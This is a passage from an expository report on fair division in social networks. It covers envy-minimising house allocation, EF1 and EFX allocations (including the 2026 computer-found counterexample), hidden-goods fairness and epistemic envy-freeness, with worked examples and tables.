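| Dan | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3 | 4 |

In allocation A, everyone except Ben has their first choice, and Ben envies the other three. In allocation B, Ben envies Ana, Cleo envies Ben and Dan envies Cleo.

| Measure | Allocation A | Allocation B |
|---|---|---|
| envious agents | 1 | 3 |
| links with envy | 3 | 3 |
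| most people envied by one agent | 3 | 1 |
| total envy, in places on the ranking | 6 | 3 |

The last row shows how many places higher the envious agent ranks the other's house than its own. Ben's envy in allocation A is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

Minimising total envy spreads envy out in this case, but concentrates it in the example with the pair and the triangle. There, the allocation with the lowest total, 84, gives one friend in the pair a house worth 10 and the other a house worth 90. A planner who cares about the worst case would instead choose the allocation with a total of 118, in which friends' houses never differ in value by more than 40.

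Counting envious agents can also rank allocations differently from counting envious links. Suppose nine agents all like only the same three houses. Six of them form a ring, and one of these, Ana, has three more friends who know only her. If those three friends get the good houses, Ana envies all three and nobody else is envious, so there is one envious agent and three envious links. If three consecutive agents in the ring get them instead, and Ana is not one of the three, the agents on either side of the group envy one person each, so there are two envious agents and two envious links.

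If all agents value the houses identically and no two houses have the same value, one agent in every linked pair envies the other, so every allocation has the same number of links with envy.

An allocation can have low average envy and still leave several agents envious. Beynier and colleagues define the degree of envy along a link as the difference in rank, divided by the largest possible difference, and average this over the network in both directions. In a large group, assigning houses at random gives an average of about 1/6. A method that guarantees a "non-envy" score (one minus this average) of 5/6 therefore guarantees little more than random assignment achieves on average. In their experiment with eight agents who all saw one another, the best allocations scored 0.98, yet the minimum possible number of envious agents averaged 2.78.

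The number of envious agents is easier to interpret but harder to minimise. One simple method chooses a set of agents with no links among them and lets them pick their favourite remaining house in turn, before everyone else. None of them will envy a friend. In a tree, such as a row, this can leave at least half the agents without envy. But in general, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the largest possible number of agents without envy, unless P = NP.

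*Minimizing Envy and Maximizing Happiness in Graphical House Allocation* (Dhar, Hota and colleagues, 2025) studies how to minimize the number of envious agents when each agent likes some houses and not others. If every agent likes exactly one house, the problem is easy in any network. Giving a house to Ana makes each of her friends who likes it envious, and no agent is counted twice because only one person can hold the house that agent likes. The planner therefore needs the allocation that minimizes the total number of envious friends, which is again a matching problem. If every agent likes two houses, the problem is NP-hard even when the agents form two groups and everyone is friends with exactly the members of the other group.

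The problem is also NP-hard when all agents like the same houses and have three friends each, even with as many houses as agents. In the complete network, however, the case of equal numbers is easy. Everyone sees everyone and no house stays empty, so each agent sees all the other houses regardless of who lives in them, and its envy depends only on its own house. In a sparser network, an agent's envy also depends on which houses its friends have.

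Empty houses cause a similar difficulty in the complete network, since the planner must decide which houses to leave empty. Hosseini, Roy and Sethia (2025), in *Fair Societies*, give an example with five agents and eight houses in which everyone is envious at first. Three separate chains of moves each end by emptying a contested house. Any one chain alone leaves all five agents envious, but all three together empty houses 2, 4 and 5, and then nobody is envious. A method that accepts only moves that immediately reduce envy could never find this solution.

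When the network is complete and there are more houses than agents, minimising the number of envious agents is NP-hard, and so is minimising the largest number of agents that any one agent envies. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the number of envious agents is easy to minimise if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked, for instance, when the houses stand along a street and each agent likes them less the further they are from a favourite spot, such as a school or a hospital. In November 2025, Hosseini and colleagues wrote that the difficulty of minimising the total number of envious comparisons was still unknown in general.

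## Fairness up to one good in a network

When no envy-free allocation exists, an organiser can still try to keep envy small. For agents who hold bundles, researchers usually check whether removing one good from the envied bundle would end the envy. Every house allocation passes this test because each agent receives only one good, but allocations can fail it when agents hold several.

### Some good or any good

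An allocation is *envy-free up to one good* (EF1) if, whenever agent i envies agent j, j's bundle contains some good g such that v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j \ {g}), where A_j \ {g} is j's bundle without g. It is *envy-free up to any good* (EFX) if the inequality holds for every good g in j's bundle. The removal is hypothetical and only measures the size of the envy. With additive valuations, EF1 lets an agent disregard the good it values most in the other bundle, while EFX lets it disregard only the good it values least.

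Suppose Ana and Ben share a bicycle worth 10 to each of them and two mugs worth 1 each.

| One agent gets | The other gets | Envy-free | EF1 | EFX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle, both mugs | nothing | no | no | no |
| bicycle, one mug | one mug | no | yes | no |
| bicycle | both mugs | no | yes | yes |

In the second row, the agent with one mug has goods worth 1 and sees goods worth 11. Removing the bicycle would leave goods worth 1, so EF1 holds, but removing the mug would still leave goods worth 10. In the third row, the agent with the mugs sees only a bicycle, and removing it leaves nothing.

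The two versions of EFX differ on goods that the envious agent doesn't value. Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, repeat an example by Benjamin Plaut and Tim Roughgarden. A bicycle is worth 2 to both agents, a lamp is worth 1 to Ana and nothing to Ben, and a radio is worth 1 to Ben and nothing to Ana. Suppose Ana gets the bicycle and the lamp and Ben gets the radio. Even without the lamp, Ben values Ana's bundle at 2 and his own at 1. The original definition ignores the lamp because Ben doesn't value it, and so accepts this allocation. Plaut and Roughgarden's stricter version counts every good, so one agent must get only the bicycle and the other must get both the lamp and the radio, one of which is useless to them. The results below use the stricter version, which can conflict with efficiency.

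### Taking turns

With additive valuations, *round-robin* picking always produces an EF1 allocation. The agents take turns in a fixed order, each taking its favourite remaining good, and repeat the order until no goods remain.

Suppose Ana picks before Ben. In every round, Ben's pick is still available when Ana chooses, so she values her own pick at least as much and never envies him. Ben may envy Ana, but only because of her first pick. He makes his first pick before her second, his second before her third, and so on, so he values his own goods at least as much as the rest of her bundle.

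With the goods from the opening example, Ana takes the bicycle, then Ben takes the desk, Cleo the radio and Ana the lamp. Ben values his desk at 10 and Ana's bundle at 15, but he would value her bundle at only 5 without the bicycle.

Round-robin does not guarantee EFX. In the example with the mugs, Ana takes the bicycle, Ben takes a mug, and Ana takes the other mug. This is the allocation in the second row of the table.

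In a network, the picking order determines who can be envious, because nobody envies an agent who picks after them. If the centre of a star picks first, it envies nobody, and the others can envy only the centre, because of its first good. Hiding that good would remove all envy between friends.

### Trading around a circle of envy

The argument for round-robin compares goods one by one, so it does not work for a left and a right boot. For all monotone valuations there is the *envy-cycle procedure*, which Richard Lipton and co-authors published in 2004, before Eric Budish formally defined EF1 in 2011. It hands out the goods one at a time:

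1. If there is an agent whom nobody envies, give that agent the next good.
2. If somebody envies every agent, find a circle of agents in which each envies the next. Give each of them the bundle it envies. Repeat until there is an agent whom nobody envies.

Such a circle always exists in step 2. A walk that starts at any agent and moves each time to someone who envies the current agent must eventually revisit an agent, because there are only finitely many agents.

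Suppose Ana values a book at 5 and a camera at 1, and Ben values the camera at 5 and the book at 1. Ana gets the camera first, so Ben envies her. Ben then gets the book because nobody envies him. Now each envies the other, so they swap.

The trading always stops. A trade changes only who owns each bundle, so agents outside the circle envy as many bundles as before. Every agent in the circle gets a bundle it prefers and therefore envies at least one fewer.

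The resulting allocation is EF1 because every good went to an agent whom nobody envied at that moment. Removing the last good added to a bundle therefore ends all envy of that bundle. This remains true after later trades, which don't change the bundle's contents and never make anyone worse off.

Removing links only removes conditions, so an EF1 allocation exists in every friendship network, unlike an envy-free one.

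The organiser must still count envy between strangers when running the envy-cycle procedure. Suppose Ana is friends with Ben, and Ben with Cleo. Cleo wants only records, and Ana and Ben have no use for them. If only envy between friends counts, three records can go to Ana, since Ben doesn't want them and Cleo doesn't see her. Then a book also goes to Ana and a camera to Ben. Ana prefers the camera and Ben the book, so they swap bundles. Ben now holds the book and three records. Cleo, who has nothing, sees his bundle and would still envy him if one record were removed.

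### The search for EFX

Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors proposed EFX in 2016. Caragiannis calls it the property "closest to fairness" in Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026). For ten years, nobody knew whether an EFX allocation of goods always exists. These are the main results when everyone sees everyone, with n agents:

| Agents | Valuations | Goods | Does an EFX allocation always exist? |
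|---|---|---|---|
| two | monotone | any number | yes (2018) |
| any number | identical, monotone | any number | yes (2018) |
| three | additive | any number | yes (2020) |
| any number | monotone, at most two different ones | any number | yes (2021) |
| any number | additive, at most three different ones | any number | yes (2025) |
| three | monotone | at most seven | yes (2026) |
| three or more | monotone | n + 5 or more | no (2026) |
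| four | additive | at most nine | yes (2026) |
| four or more | additive | any number | open |

An EFX allocation is simple to construct for two agents. One agent divides the goods into two bundles that are EFX by its own valuation, and the other chooses. Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn needed a long proof to show that such an allocation always exists for three agents with additive valuations.

*EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, April 2026) answers the question in the negative with an example of three agents with monotone valuations and eight goods, for whom every complete allocation violates EFX. Any such example needs at least eight goods.

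### A computer search

The counterexample came from a SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Akrami and colleagues wrote a formula which is true exactly when the agents' preferences leave no EFX allocation. For every agent and every two bundles, a variable records which bundle the agent prefers. The formula requires three things:

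- Adding goods to a bundle never makes it worse.
- If an agent prefers B to A and C to B, it prefers C to A.
- In every allocation, some agent prefers another's bundle to its own even after the removal of some good.

Seven goods form 128 bundles and 8,128 pairs of bundles, which makes 24,384 variables for three agents. There are too many possible preferences to check one by one, since a single agent could rank the 35 bundles of three goods alone in about 10⁴⁰ orders. The solver took about 30 hours to prove that no preferences satisfy the formula, so an EFX allocation always exists for three agents and seven goods. A second program checked the 35-gigabyte proof. Akrami and colleagues also used Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs, to show that the formula correctly expresses the question.

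They expected the same answer for eight goods but doubted that a solver could reach it, since six goods had taken half a second and seven more than a day. So they identified the seven comparisons the solver had settled first in its long proof. Fixing each one way or the other gives 128 cases, and they tried a few at random with eight goods. After 20 hours, the solver found preferences for which no EFX allocation exists. Three independent programs then confirmed this by checking all 3⁸ = 6,561 possible allocations.

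The output was hard to learn anything from because it consisted of three rankings of all 256 bundles, as Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) point out in *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations*. In May 2026 they published examples of the same size that a person can check by hand, because the three agents' preferences are identical once the goods are renamed. The two groups have since written a joint paper, which contains a simpler version.

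### Three agents and eight goods

The goods are two each of the types A, B and C, plus x and y. Ana's letter is A, Ben's is B and Cleo's is C. Ana values pairs of goods as follows:

| Pair | Value to Ana |
|---|---|
| A and y | 6 |
| B and C | 5 |
| A and x | 4 |
| B and y, or C and y | 3 |
| A and B, or A and C | 2 |
| any other pair | 1 |

A single good is worth 1 to her, and a larger bundle is worth as much as the best pair in it, except that any bundle containing a B, a C and x is worth 7. Ben and Cleo have the same table with their own letters in place of A. For example, Ben's best pair is B and y, and his exception is any bundle containing an A, a C and x.

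Leave out the exception at first. An agent with fewer than two goods would envy someone even after a removal, so the bundles must have sizes 2, 3 and 3 or 2, 2 and 4. Suppose Ana holds y. A check of the cases shows that she must hold exactly an A and y. Ben then needs B and x or else A and C to be content, and Cleo needs C and x or else A and B. Only one x and one A are left, so one of them must take x and the other A. Say Ben takes B and x, and Cleo takes A and B. If Cleo also got a C, Ben would see A and C, worth 5 to him, after the removal of her B, and he has only 4. Both Cs must therefore go to Ben:

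- Ana: A, y
- Ben: B, C, C, x
- Cleo: A, B

Without the exception, this allocation is EFX, and the only other EFX allocations come from exchanging the agents' roles along with their letters. With the exception, it is no longer EFX, because after one C is removed from Ben's bundle, Ana values the remaining B, C and x at 7 and her own bundle at 6.

The exception could also have created a new EFX allocation by making somebody content with an exceptional bundle. Suppose Ana holds B, C and x. After the removal of a good, Ben could still see B and x in her bundle, and Cleo could see C and x, each pair worth 4 to the one who sees it. Since x is gone, Ben needs B and y or A and C, and Cleo needs C and y or A and B. If Ben took B and y, no B or y would be left for Cleo's pairs. Likewise, if Cleo took C and y, Ben could have neither of his. So Ben takes A and C, Cleo takes A and B, and only y is left.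 Whoever gets y, Ben or Cleo will have a pair worth only 5 and see a favourite pair, worth 6, in that person's bundle after a removal, so no EFX allocation exists.

In this example, B and C are worth 1 each to Ana but 5 together, like a left and a right boot. The failure does not depend on this complementarity. EFX only involves which of two bundles an agent prefers, so the values can change as long as their order stays the same. Akrami and colleagues first break ties so that a bundle is always worth more than any part of it. They then give a bundle at level k of an agent's ranking a value proportional to 1 − 256⁻ᵏ. Each step up the ranking adds far less than the step before, so a good always adds less to a larger bundle than to a smaller one that is part of it. Even valuations with such diminishing returns, called *submodular*, therefore do not guarantee an EFX allocation.

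An allocation is α-EFX if every agent values its own bundle at least α times as much as any other agent's bundle with any one good removed. For general monotone valuations, no fixed α above 0 can always be achieved. For submodular valuations, the largest α that can always be achieved is between 1/2 and 0.958. Three agents can always have an exact EFX allocation if the organiser may leave one good unassigned.

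### Additive valuations and chores

None of these examples has additive valuations. In October 2026, Mahabadi and colleagues described the additive question as open for four or more agents. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation and Two Compatible Valuations* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 30 November 2026) lists only special cases, such as four agents with at most nine goods, or any number of agents when every good has one of two values. Its own theorem covers three agents, one of whom may have any monotone valuation. The other two must have compatible valuations, meaning there are no two ways of splitting the same goods in two such that one agent prefers both halves of the first split to both halves of the second and the other agent has the opposite preference. Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues found their first proof with the help of an AI.

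Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations*, an entry in a collection of unsolved problems, asks for an additive counterexample, which would need at least four agents. Epoch AI sees some evidence that one exists in a June 2026 result about chores. For chores, EFX means that an agent's envy must end whichever one of its own chores is removed. He and Tao (2026), in *EFX for Additive Chores*, give an example with 13 chores and additive costs:

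| | 3 large chores | 5 chores of type P | 5 chores of type Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 20 each | 1 each | 7 each |
| Cleo and Dan | 20 each | 7 each | 1 each |

A short count shows that nobody can hold two large chores. One agent, say Ana, therefore has none, and the others have one each.

Next, everyone must assign Ana's bundle a cost of at least 20. If Ben, for example, assigned it a lower cost, he could hold only his large chore. Cleo and Dan could then hold at most one small chore each, or they would envy Ben even after a removal. Ana would have at least eight small chores, which would cost her at least 23 after a removal, so she would envy Ben.

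A bundle of small chores costs all four agents at least 20 only if it contains at least three of each type. Ana's cost is then at least 24, or 23 without her cheapest chore. At most two chores of each type remain for the other three agents, so one of them has no chore of type Q. Ana puts the cost of that agent's bundle at 22 or less, so she envies that agent.

This does not settle the question for goods. He and Tao stress that an EFX allocation of chores can fail to exist with only two different cost functions, whereas additive goods always have an EFX allocation with up to three different valuations. The overview in *EFX Allocations for Three Agents and Seven or Eight Chores* (2026) states that an EFX allocation always exists for three agents and up to six additive chores.

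### EFX between friends

*Relaxations of Envy-Freeness Over Graphs* (Payan, Sengupta and Viswanathan, 2022) requires EFX only between linked agents in a network. An allocation satisfies this condition if v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j \ {g}) for every link from i to j and every good g in A_j. Links are mutual, so the condition applies in both directions. Every EFX allocation satisfies it in any network, but an allocation that is not EFX can also satisfy it if EFX fails only between agents who are not linked.

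If the network consists of separate groups, the organiser can give everything to one group, since agents with nothing do not envy each other. The problem is therefore interesting only in connected networks.

A star always has such an allocation, for any monotone valuations:

1. Divide the goods into as many bundles as there are agents, so that the bundles are EFX by the centre's valuation.
2. Let the other agents choose a bundle each, one after another.
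3. Give the last bundle to the centre.

The centre values each bundle at least as much as any other with one good removed, so any of them is acceptable to it. Every other agent compares its bundle only with the centre's. That bundle was still available when the agent chose, so the agent does not envy the centre at all.

Step 1 is always possible, by a method that Plaut and Roughgarden devised for agents with identical valuations. The method starts with any division. If some bundle would still be worth more than the least valuable bundle after losing some good, the method moves that good to the least valuable bundle, and it repeats this until no such good is left. The smallest value never falls, because the bundle that loses the good stays above it. Each move also makes the sorted list of bundle values higher, or leaves those values unchanged and makes the least valuable bundle larger. Because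 there are finitely many divisions, the process ends.

Suppose Ana is the centre and values the bicycle at 10, the desk at 8, and the lamp and the radio at 6 each.

| Bundles | Values to Ana | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| bicycle, desk / lamp / radio | 18, 6, 6 | desk joins the lamp |
| bicycle / desk, lamp / radio | 10, 14, 6 | lamp joins the radio |
| bicycle / desk / lamp, radio | 10, 8, 12 | none |

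Ben and Cleo now choose. If they leave Ana the desk, which is worth 8 to her, she envies both of them. But removing the bicycle ends her envy of whoever has it, and removing either the lamp or the radio ends her envy of whoever has those two, because the remaining one is worth only 6 to her.

An exactly envy-free allocation may not exist in a star, even when all valuations are identical. With additive valuations, computing the EFX allocation takes O(mn³) steps for m goods and n agents. For general monotone valuations, step 1 may require exponentially many questions about the centre's values.

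### A triangle and a path

Three agents in a triangle all see one another, so the example with eight goods applies and an EFX allocation may not exist. Removing one link leaves a path, which is a star with two outer agents, so an allocation that is EFX along the links always exists.

The triangle in the example fails narrowly. When Ana holds A and y, Ben holds B, C, C and x, and Cleo holds A and B, Ana's comparison with Ben is the only one of the six that violates EFX. The allocation is therefore acceptable if Ana and Ben are not friends. If a different pair are not friends, those two can take the roles of Ana and Ben. The allocation would also be acceptable if Ana did not compare her bundle with Ben's, even if he still compared his with hers.

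A triangle inside a larger network does not always rule out an EFX allocation, because agents outside it can take some of the goods. Akrami and colleagues extend their example to four agents by adding a ninth good, z, and Dan, who has the same tastes as Ana. Ana and Dan value z more than everything else together, while Ben and Cleo give it no value. When everyone sees everyone, no EFX allocation exists. Whoever holds z can hold nothing else, or Ana or Dan would envy them even after a removal. If Ana or Dan holds z, the other three must divide the original eight goods, as in the three-agent example. If Ben or Cleo holds z, they envy someone with several goods.

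If the link between Ana and Dan is removed, Ben and Cleo still form one triangle with Ana and another with Dan. But Ana can now take both z and y, since Dan doesn't see her bundle. The other seven goods go to Dan, Ben and Cleo in an EFX allocation, which always exists for seven goods and three agents. Each of the three gets at least one good. In Ana's bundle, Ben and Cleo see z, which they don't want, and y, which is worth 1 to them and so no more than what they have. Ana envies nobody because she has z.

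The 2026 counterexamples all assume complete networks. Whether a connected network with a missing link can also fail appears to be an open question.

### Copying a friend's valuation

The proof for stars works because the outer agents don't compare their bundles with one another's and can choose before the centre. Payan and colleagues apply the same idea to other networks. They treat each outer agent as if it had a friend's valuation, find an EFX allocation for these simpler valuations, and then let the outer agents choose before their friends.

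The first extension replaces the centre with a core of several agents who have identical valuations. The outer agents may have any valuations and any friends in the core, but no links among themselves. The organiser divides the goods using the core's valuation, the outer agents choose, and the core agents take what is left. For example, if two of four agents have identical valuations, placing them in the core gives an allocation that is EFX for every pair except possibly the two outer agents.

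A path of four agents needs a different theorem. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan form a path in that order. If we replace Ana's valuation with Ben's and Dan's with Cleo's, only two different valuations remain, and Ryoga Mahara proved that an EFX allocation always exists in that case. Ana then uses her real valuation to choose between her bundle and Ben's, and Dan does the same with his bundle and Cleo's. Ben and Cleo take the bundles left over. Either of Ana's and Ben's original bundles satisfies EFX for Ben, however the other bundles are distributed, and the same holds for Cleo with her original bundle and Dan's. Ana and Dan don't envy their only friends because they chose first. The argument also covers two stars whose centres are friends.

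With additive valuations, the 2025 theorem for three different valuations extends the same argument to every connected network in which at most three agents have more than one friend. Examples are a path of five agents, and a triangle with any number of further agents who are each friends with one of its corners. The argument does not cover a path of six agents, because four of them have two friends each.

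In another result, the core agents' additive valuations may differ as long as they rank the goods in the same order, but each outer agent's friends in the core must have identical valuations. Payan and colleagues show with an example why their method needs this last condition. Ben is friends with both Ana and Cleo, who rank six goods in compatible orders. If Ben uses Cleo's valuation, one possible division gives Ana the first two goods and lets Ben choose between two bundles of the others. The better bundle is worth 2 to him, while Ana's first good alone is worth 8, so he envies her even if he ignores the second good. An acceptable allocation exists because the three form a star, but using Cleo's valuation doesn't lead to it.

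### Goods together with chores

The star results also hold for chores with additive costs. The proof for four agents in a row does not work for chores, because it needs an EFX allocation to exist whenever there are only two different valuations, and the example by He and Tao shows that this can fail.

When the items include both goods and chores and every agent sees every other, an EFX allocation may not exist, even if preferences are *lexicographic*, meaning that an agent's most important item outweighs all the others together, the second most important outweighs all those after it, and so on. Payan and colleagues prove that an allocation that is EFX along the links always exists for such preferences if the network has two agents at least four links apart, such as the ends of a path of five agents.

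Call those two agents Ana and Eve. Each of Ana's friends takes one good, and Ana gets the rest. Each of Eve's friends gets one chore, and Eve gets the rest. Everyone else gets nothing. If Ana's friends pick their favourite goods, each prefers that one good to everything Ana has. If Eve's friends get the chores Eve dislikes most, Eve would not want to swap with them. The distance between Ana and Eve matters because a person with a chore would envy a friend who held a good, even if that good were removed. With four links between Ana and Eve, none of Ana's friends is friends with any of Eve's friends.

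### Sweeping along a path

For longer paths, Payan and colleagues tested a simple procedure on a computer. The first agent starts with all the goods. The procedure moves along the path one link at a time, to the end and back. If the two agents at a link violate EFX, one of them divides their combined goods into two bundles, going from the most to the least valuable good and adding each to the bundle that is worth less so far. The other agent chooses a bundle. This restores EFX at that link but may break it at the previous one, so the procedure repeats the sweep until no link violates EFX.

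The data came from Spliddit, a website where people enter real allocation problems and divide 1,000 points among the goods to show their values. Payan and colleagues took all 3,392 problems with three or more agents and placed the agents in a row. The procedure found an allocation that was EFX along the path every time:

| Sweeps to the end and back | Problems |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,087 |
| 2 | 296 |
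| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 |

This is encouraging, but with additive valuations, paths of up to five agents always have such an allocation, so only the problems with six or more agents test the open cases. People's real valuations may also be far from the worst case.

A proof would have to show that the procedure always stops, usually by finding a quantity that can only move in one direction from one sweep to the next. Total envy between neighbours seemed a natural candidate, but it rose at some point in 273 problems. Another candidate, the smallest value that any agent placed on its own bundle, sometimes fell. The total envy that remains after removing the least valuable good rose in only one problem, where it would not have risen if two agents had swapped the roles of divider and chooser. Payan and colleagues did not find a rule for assigning these roles that provably works for every path.

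## What agents know about each other's shares

Envy can depend on what agents know about each other's bundles as well as on the goods themselves. EF1 and EFX remove a good from the envied bundle only hypothetically, but an organiser can get a similar effect in practice by letting owners hide some of their goods. Agents may also see only a few bundles and have to guess who holds the other goods.

### Hidden goods

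An allocation is *envy-free up to k hidden goods* (HEF-k) if there is a set S of at most k goods such that v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j \ S) for every pair of agents i and j. Each agent still counts any of its own goods that are in S. Hadi Hosseini and co-authors proposed this notion and a stricter *uniform* version, uHEF-k, in *Fair Division through Information Withholding*. In the uniform version, S contains at most one good from each bundle. Payan and colleagues apply both versions to networks by requiring the inequality only between linked agents.

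With k = 0, HEF-k is ordinary envy-freeness. If S may contain all the goods, every allocation satisfies HEF-k, so the aim is to keep k small.

EF1 limits the envy between each pair of agents, but it can take many hidden goods to end all envy at once. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2022), in *Hide, Not Seek*, give an example with three agents and six goods:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
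| Ana | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Cleo | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose Ana gets goods 1 and 5, Ben 3 and 4, and Cleo 2 and 6. Everyone envies everyone else, but the allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1). Ben wouldn't envy Ana without good 5, and Cleo wouldn't envy her without good 1, so Ana has to hide both to prevent this envy. Cleo has to hide both of her goods for the same reason, and Ben has to hide good 3. Only good 4 can stay visible, although these agents also have an envy-free allocation, in which Ana gets 3 and 6, Ben 2 and 5, and Cleo 1 and 4.

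Every uHEF-k allocation is EF1, because hiding one good from an agent's bundle ends everyone's envy of that bundle. Neither EFX nor uHEF-k implies the other. If three agents hold one good each and each prefers the next one's good, the allocation is EFX, but all three goods must be hidden to end the envy. If Ana has the bicycle and one mug and Ben has the other mug, hiding the bicycle ends Ben's envy, but the allocation is not EFX.

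### One hidden good for each agent in a vertex cover

When all agents can see each other's shares and valuations are additive, hiding n − 1 goods is always enough to prevent envy. Some cases need that many. If n agents all want the same n − 1 goods and each good goes to a different agent, the agent left with nothing will envy someone unless every good is hidden.

A sparse network needs fewer. Payan and colleagues prove that if a network has a vertex cover of k agents and valuations are additive, k hidden goods are enough, at most one from each agent in the cover. The method is round-robin picking with two extra rules:

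1. In every round, the agents in the cover pick before all the others.
2. Each agent in the cover hides the first good it picks.

The procedure leaves no visible envy between friends. Suppose Ana and Ben are friends and Ana picks before Ben. At least one of them is in the cover, and agents in the cover pick first, so Ana must be in it and her first pick is hidden. As in any round-robin, Ana does not envy Ben, and he can envy her only because of that pick. If Ben is also in the cover, he hides his own first pick, which only makes his bundle look smaller to Ana.

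In a star, the centre alone is a vertex cover, so one hidden good is enough. Suppose Ana is the centre, her friends are Ben, Cleo and Dan, and there are seven goods worth 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 to everybody. The total is 49, which does not divide by four, so no complete allocation is graph envy-free. Round-robin picking with Ana first gives:

| | First pick | Second pick | Value of the bundle | Value that friends see |
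|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| Ben | 9 | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| Cleo | 8 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Dan | 7 | – | 7 | 7 |

Ana has more than anyone else. The others compare themselves only with her, and each has more than the 6 they can see in her share. If all four saw one another, this allocation would also require Ben and Cleo to hide their first picks.

For 100 agents, the method hides at most 1 good in a star, 50 in a row or a ring, and 99 in the complete network. If the network consists of separate groups, the organiser can give all the goods to the group with the smallest vertex cover, because agents in the other groups see only empty bundles.

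The organiser first has to find a vertex cover, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. A simple algorithm finds a cover at most twice as large as the smallest. It picks any link, adds both of its ends to the cover, deletes every link to either agent, and repeats until no links are left. The cover is at most twice the smallest size because the picked links have no agents in common, and every cover must include at least one end of each.

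### When fewer hidden goods are enough

Payan and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee hiding fewer goods than there are agents in a smallest vertex cover. If the network has separate groups, the bound is the size of the smallest cover found in any one group. Suppose n agents share n³ goods, and every agent values good j at 1 + 1/2ʲ. A bundle of s goods is then worth at least s but less than s + 1, and different bundles always have different values. Some connected group must receive at least n² goods.

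If everyone in that group has at least one good, then in every linked pair one friend envies the other until one of the two hides something, so the agents who hide goods form a vertex cover of the group. If someone has nothing, somebody else has at least n goods, and a chain of friends connects them. Wherever the number of goods rises from one friend to the next along this chain, the friend with more must hide at least the difference. These differences add up to at least n, which is more than the size of a smallest vertex cover.

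For this set of goods, k hidden goods are enough exactly when the network has a vertex cover of k agents. Minimising the number of hidden goods is therefore NP-hard even when all agents have identical valuations.

With other goods, hiding far fewer may be enough. Payan and colleagues give an example in which one agent links a star to a group whose members are all friends with each other. There are 101 agents, with 50 in the star and 50 in the group, and the network's smallest vertex cover also has 50 agents. If there are 101 goods, hiding two is enough for any additive valuations. The centre of the star picks first, then the star's other members, then the connecting agent, and then the star's members pick again in the same order. The group's members get nothing. The centre hides its first pick, and the connecting agent hides its only good, which one member of the group would otherwise see.

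This example depends on the number of goods. In *Fair Division with Minimal Withheld Information in Social Networks*, Bliznets, Bukov and Sagunov (2023) look for the largest number of goods that can be allocated in a given network so that nobody envies a friend, if each agent hides at most one good and all agents together hide at most k. For three mutual friends and k = 1, the answer is one good. With two or more goods that differ slightly in value to everybody, either someone has nothing and can see a friend's good, or all three hold bundles of different value and two of them need to hide something. With k = 2 there is no limit, because two of the friends form a vertex cover.

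Bliznets and colleagues found an algorithm that solves this problem in polynomial time for every fixed k. It also identifies the agents who should hide a good and an order in which the agents can pick. The exponent in its running time grows with k, which is probably unavoidable because the problem is W[1]-hard in k.

Ordinary problems usually require hiding far fewer goods than these worst cases. In the experiments in *Fair Division through Information Withholding*, on synthetic preferences and real ones from Spliddit, hiding a few goods eliminated all envy. Existing methods for finding EF1 allocations came close to the minimum number of hidden goods, although they weren't designed to minimise it. The experiments assume that everyone can see everyone else's unhidden goods, so a sparser friendship network would need no more hidden goods than this.

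### Guessing who has the rest

An agent who sees only some of the bundles can still reason about the others. Aziz and colleagues illustrate this with three reviewers who have to divide four papers. In this report's names, the values are:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

No complete allocation is envy-free. Ana and Ben have the same tastes, so their bundles must be worth the same to both. That is possible only if one gets paper 2 and the other paper 3, or if neither gets anything, and in both cases they envy Cleo.

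Now suppose Ana gets paper 1, Ben papers 2 and 3, and Cleo paper 4, and each knows only their own papers. Ana values her paper at 10 and would envy Ben if she knew he had papers worth 12 to her. But as far as she knows, one of the others could have paper 2, worth 6 to her, and the other papers 3 and 4, worth 7. Likewise, as far as Cleo knows, one of the others could have papers 1 and 2 and the other paper 3, in which case she would envy neither. Ben would not envy anyone even if he knew who had which papers.

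Such an allocation is *epistemically envy-free*. In a friendship network, each agent sees its own bundle and those of its friends. The allocation is epistemically envy-free in the network if, for every agent i, two conditions hold:

- Agent i does not envy any friend.
- The goods that i cannot see could be divided among i's non-friends so that i would envy none of them.

Different agents may imagine different divisions, and none of these has to match the real one. In a network without links, agents know only their own bundles, as in the example. If every agent sees every other agent's bundle, the condition is ordinary envy-freeness.

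Epistemic envy-freeness is also the same as ordinary envy-freeness when each agent has exactly one non-friend, because that person must hold everything the agent cannot see. Cleo could work out that Ana had the camera in this way. The camera allocation that was graph envy-free in the path is therefore not epistemically envy-free there.

As with graph envy-freeness, adding a link never makes an unfair allocation fair, but for a different reason. The link gives an agent information, which can make her envy someone other than her new neighbor. If Ana learns that Cleo has paper 4, she does not want it, but she can now infer that Ben has papers 2 and 3, and she envies him.

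Almost every network gives a different notion of fairness. Aziz and colleagues show that the only redundancy comes from agents with exactly one non-friend, which leaves (2ⁿ⁻¹ − n + 1)ⁿ distinct notions for n agents, or 625 for four agents.

### Between envy-freeness and proportionality

When the network has no links, epistemic envy-freeness falls between two older conditions, envy-freeness and *proportionality*, which requires that each of n agents value its bundle at at least 1/n of its value for all the goods. The table lists five conditions from strongest to weakest for additive valuations.

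| Condition | Each agent must value its own bundle at least as much as |
|---|---|
| envy-free | every other agent's bundle |
| epistemically envy-free | every other bundle in some division of the goods it does not hold |
| min-max share | the best bundle in the division that makes the best bundle as small as possible |
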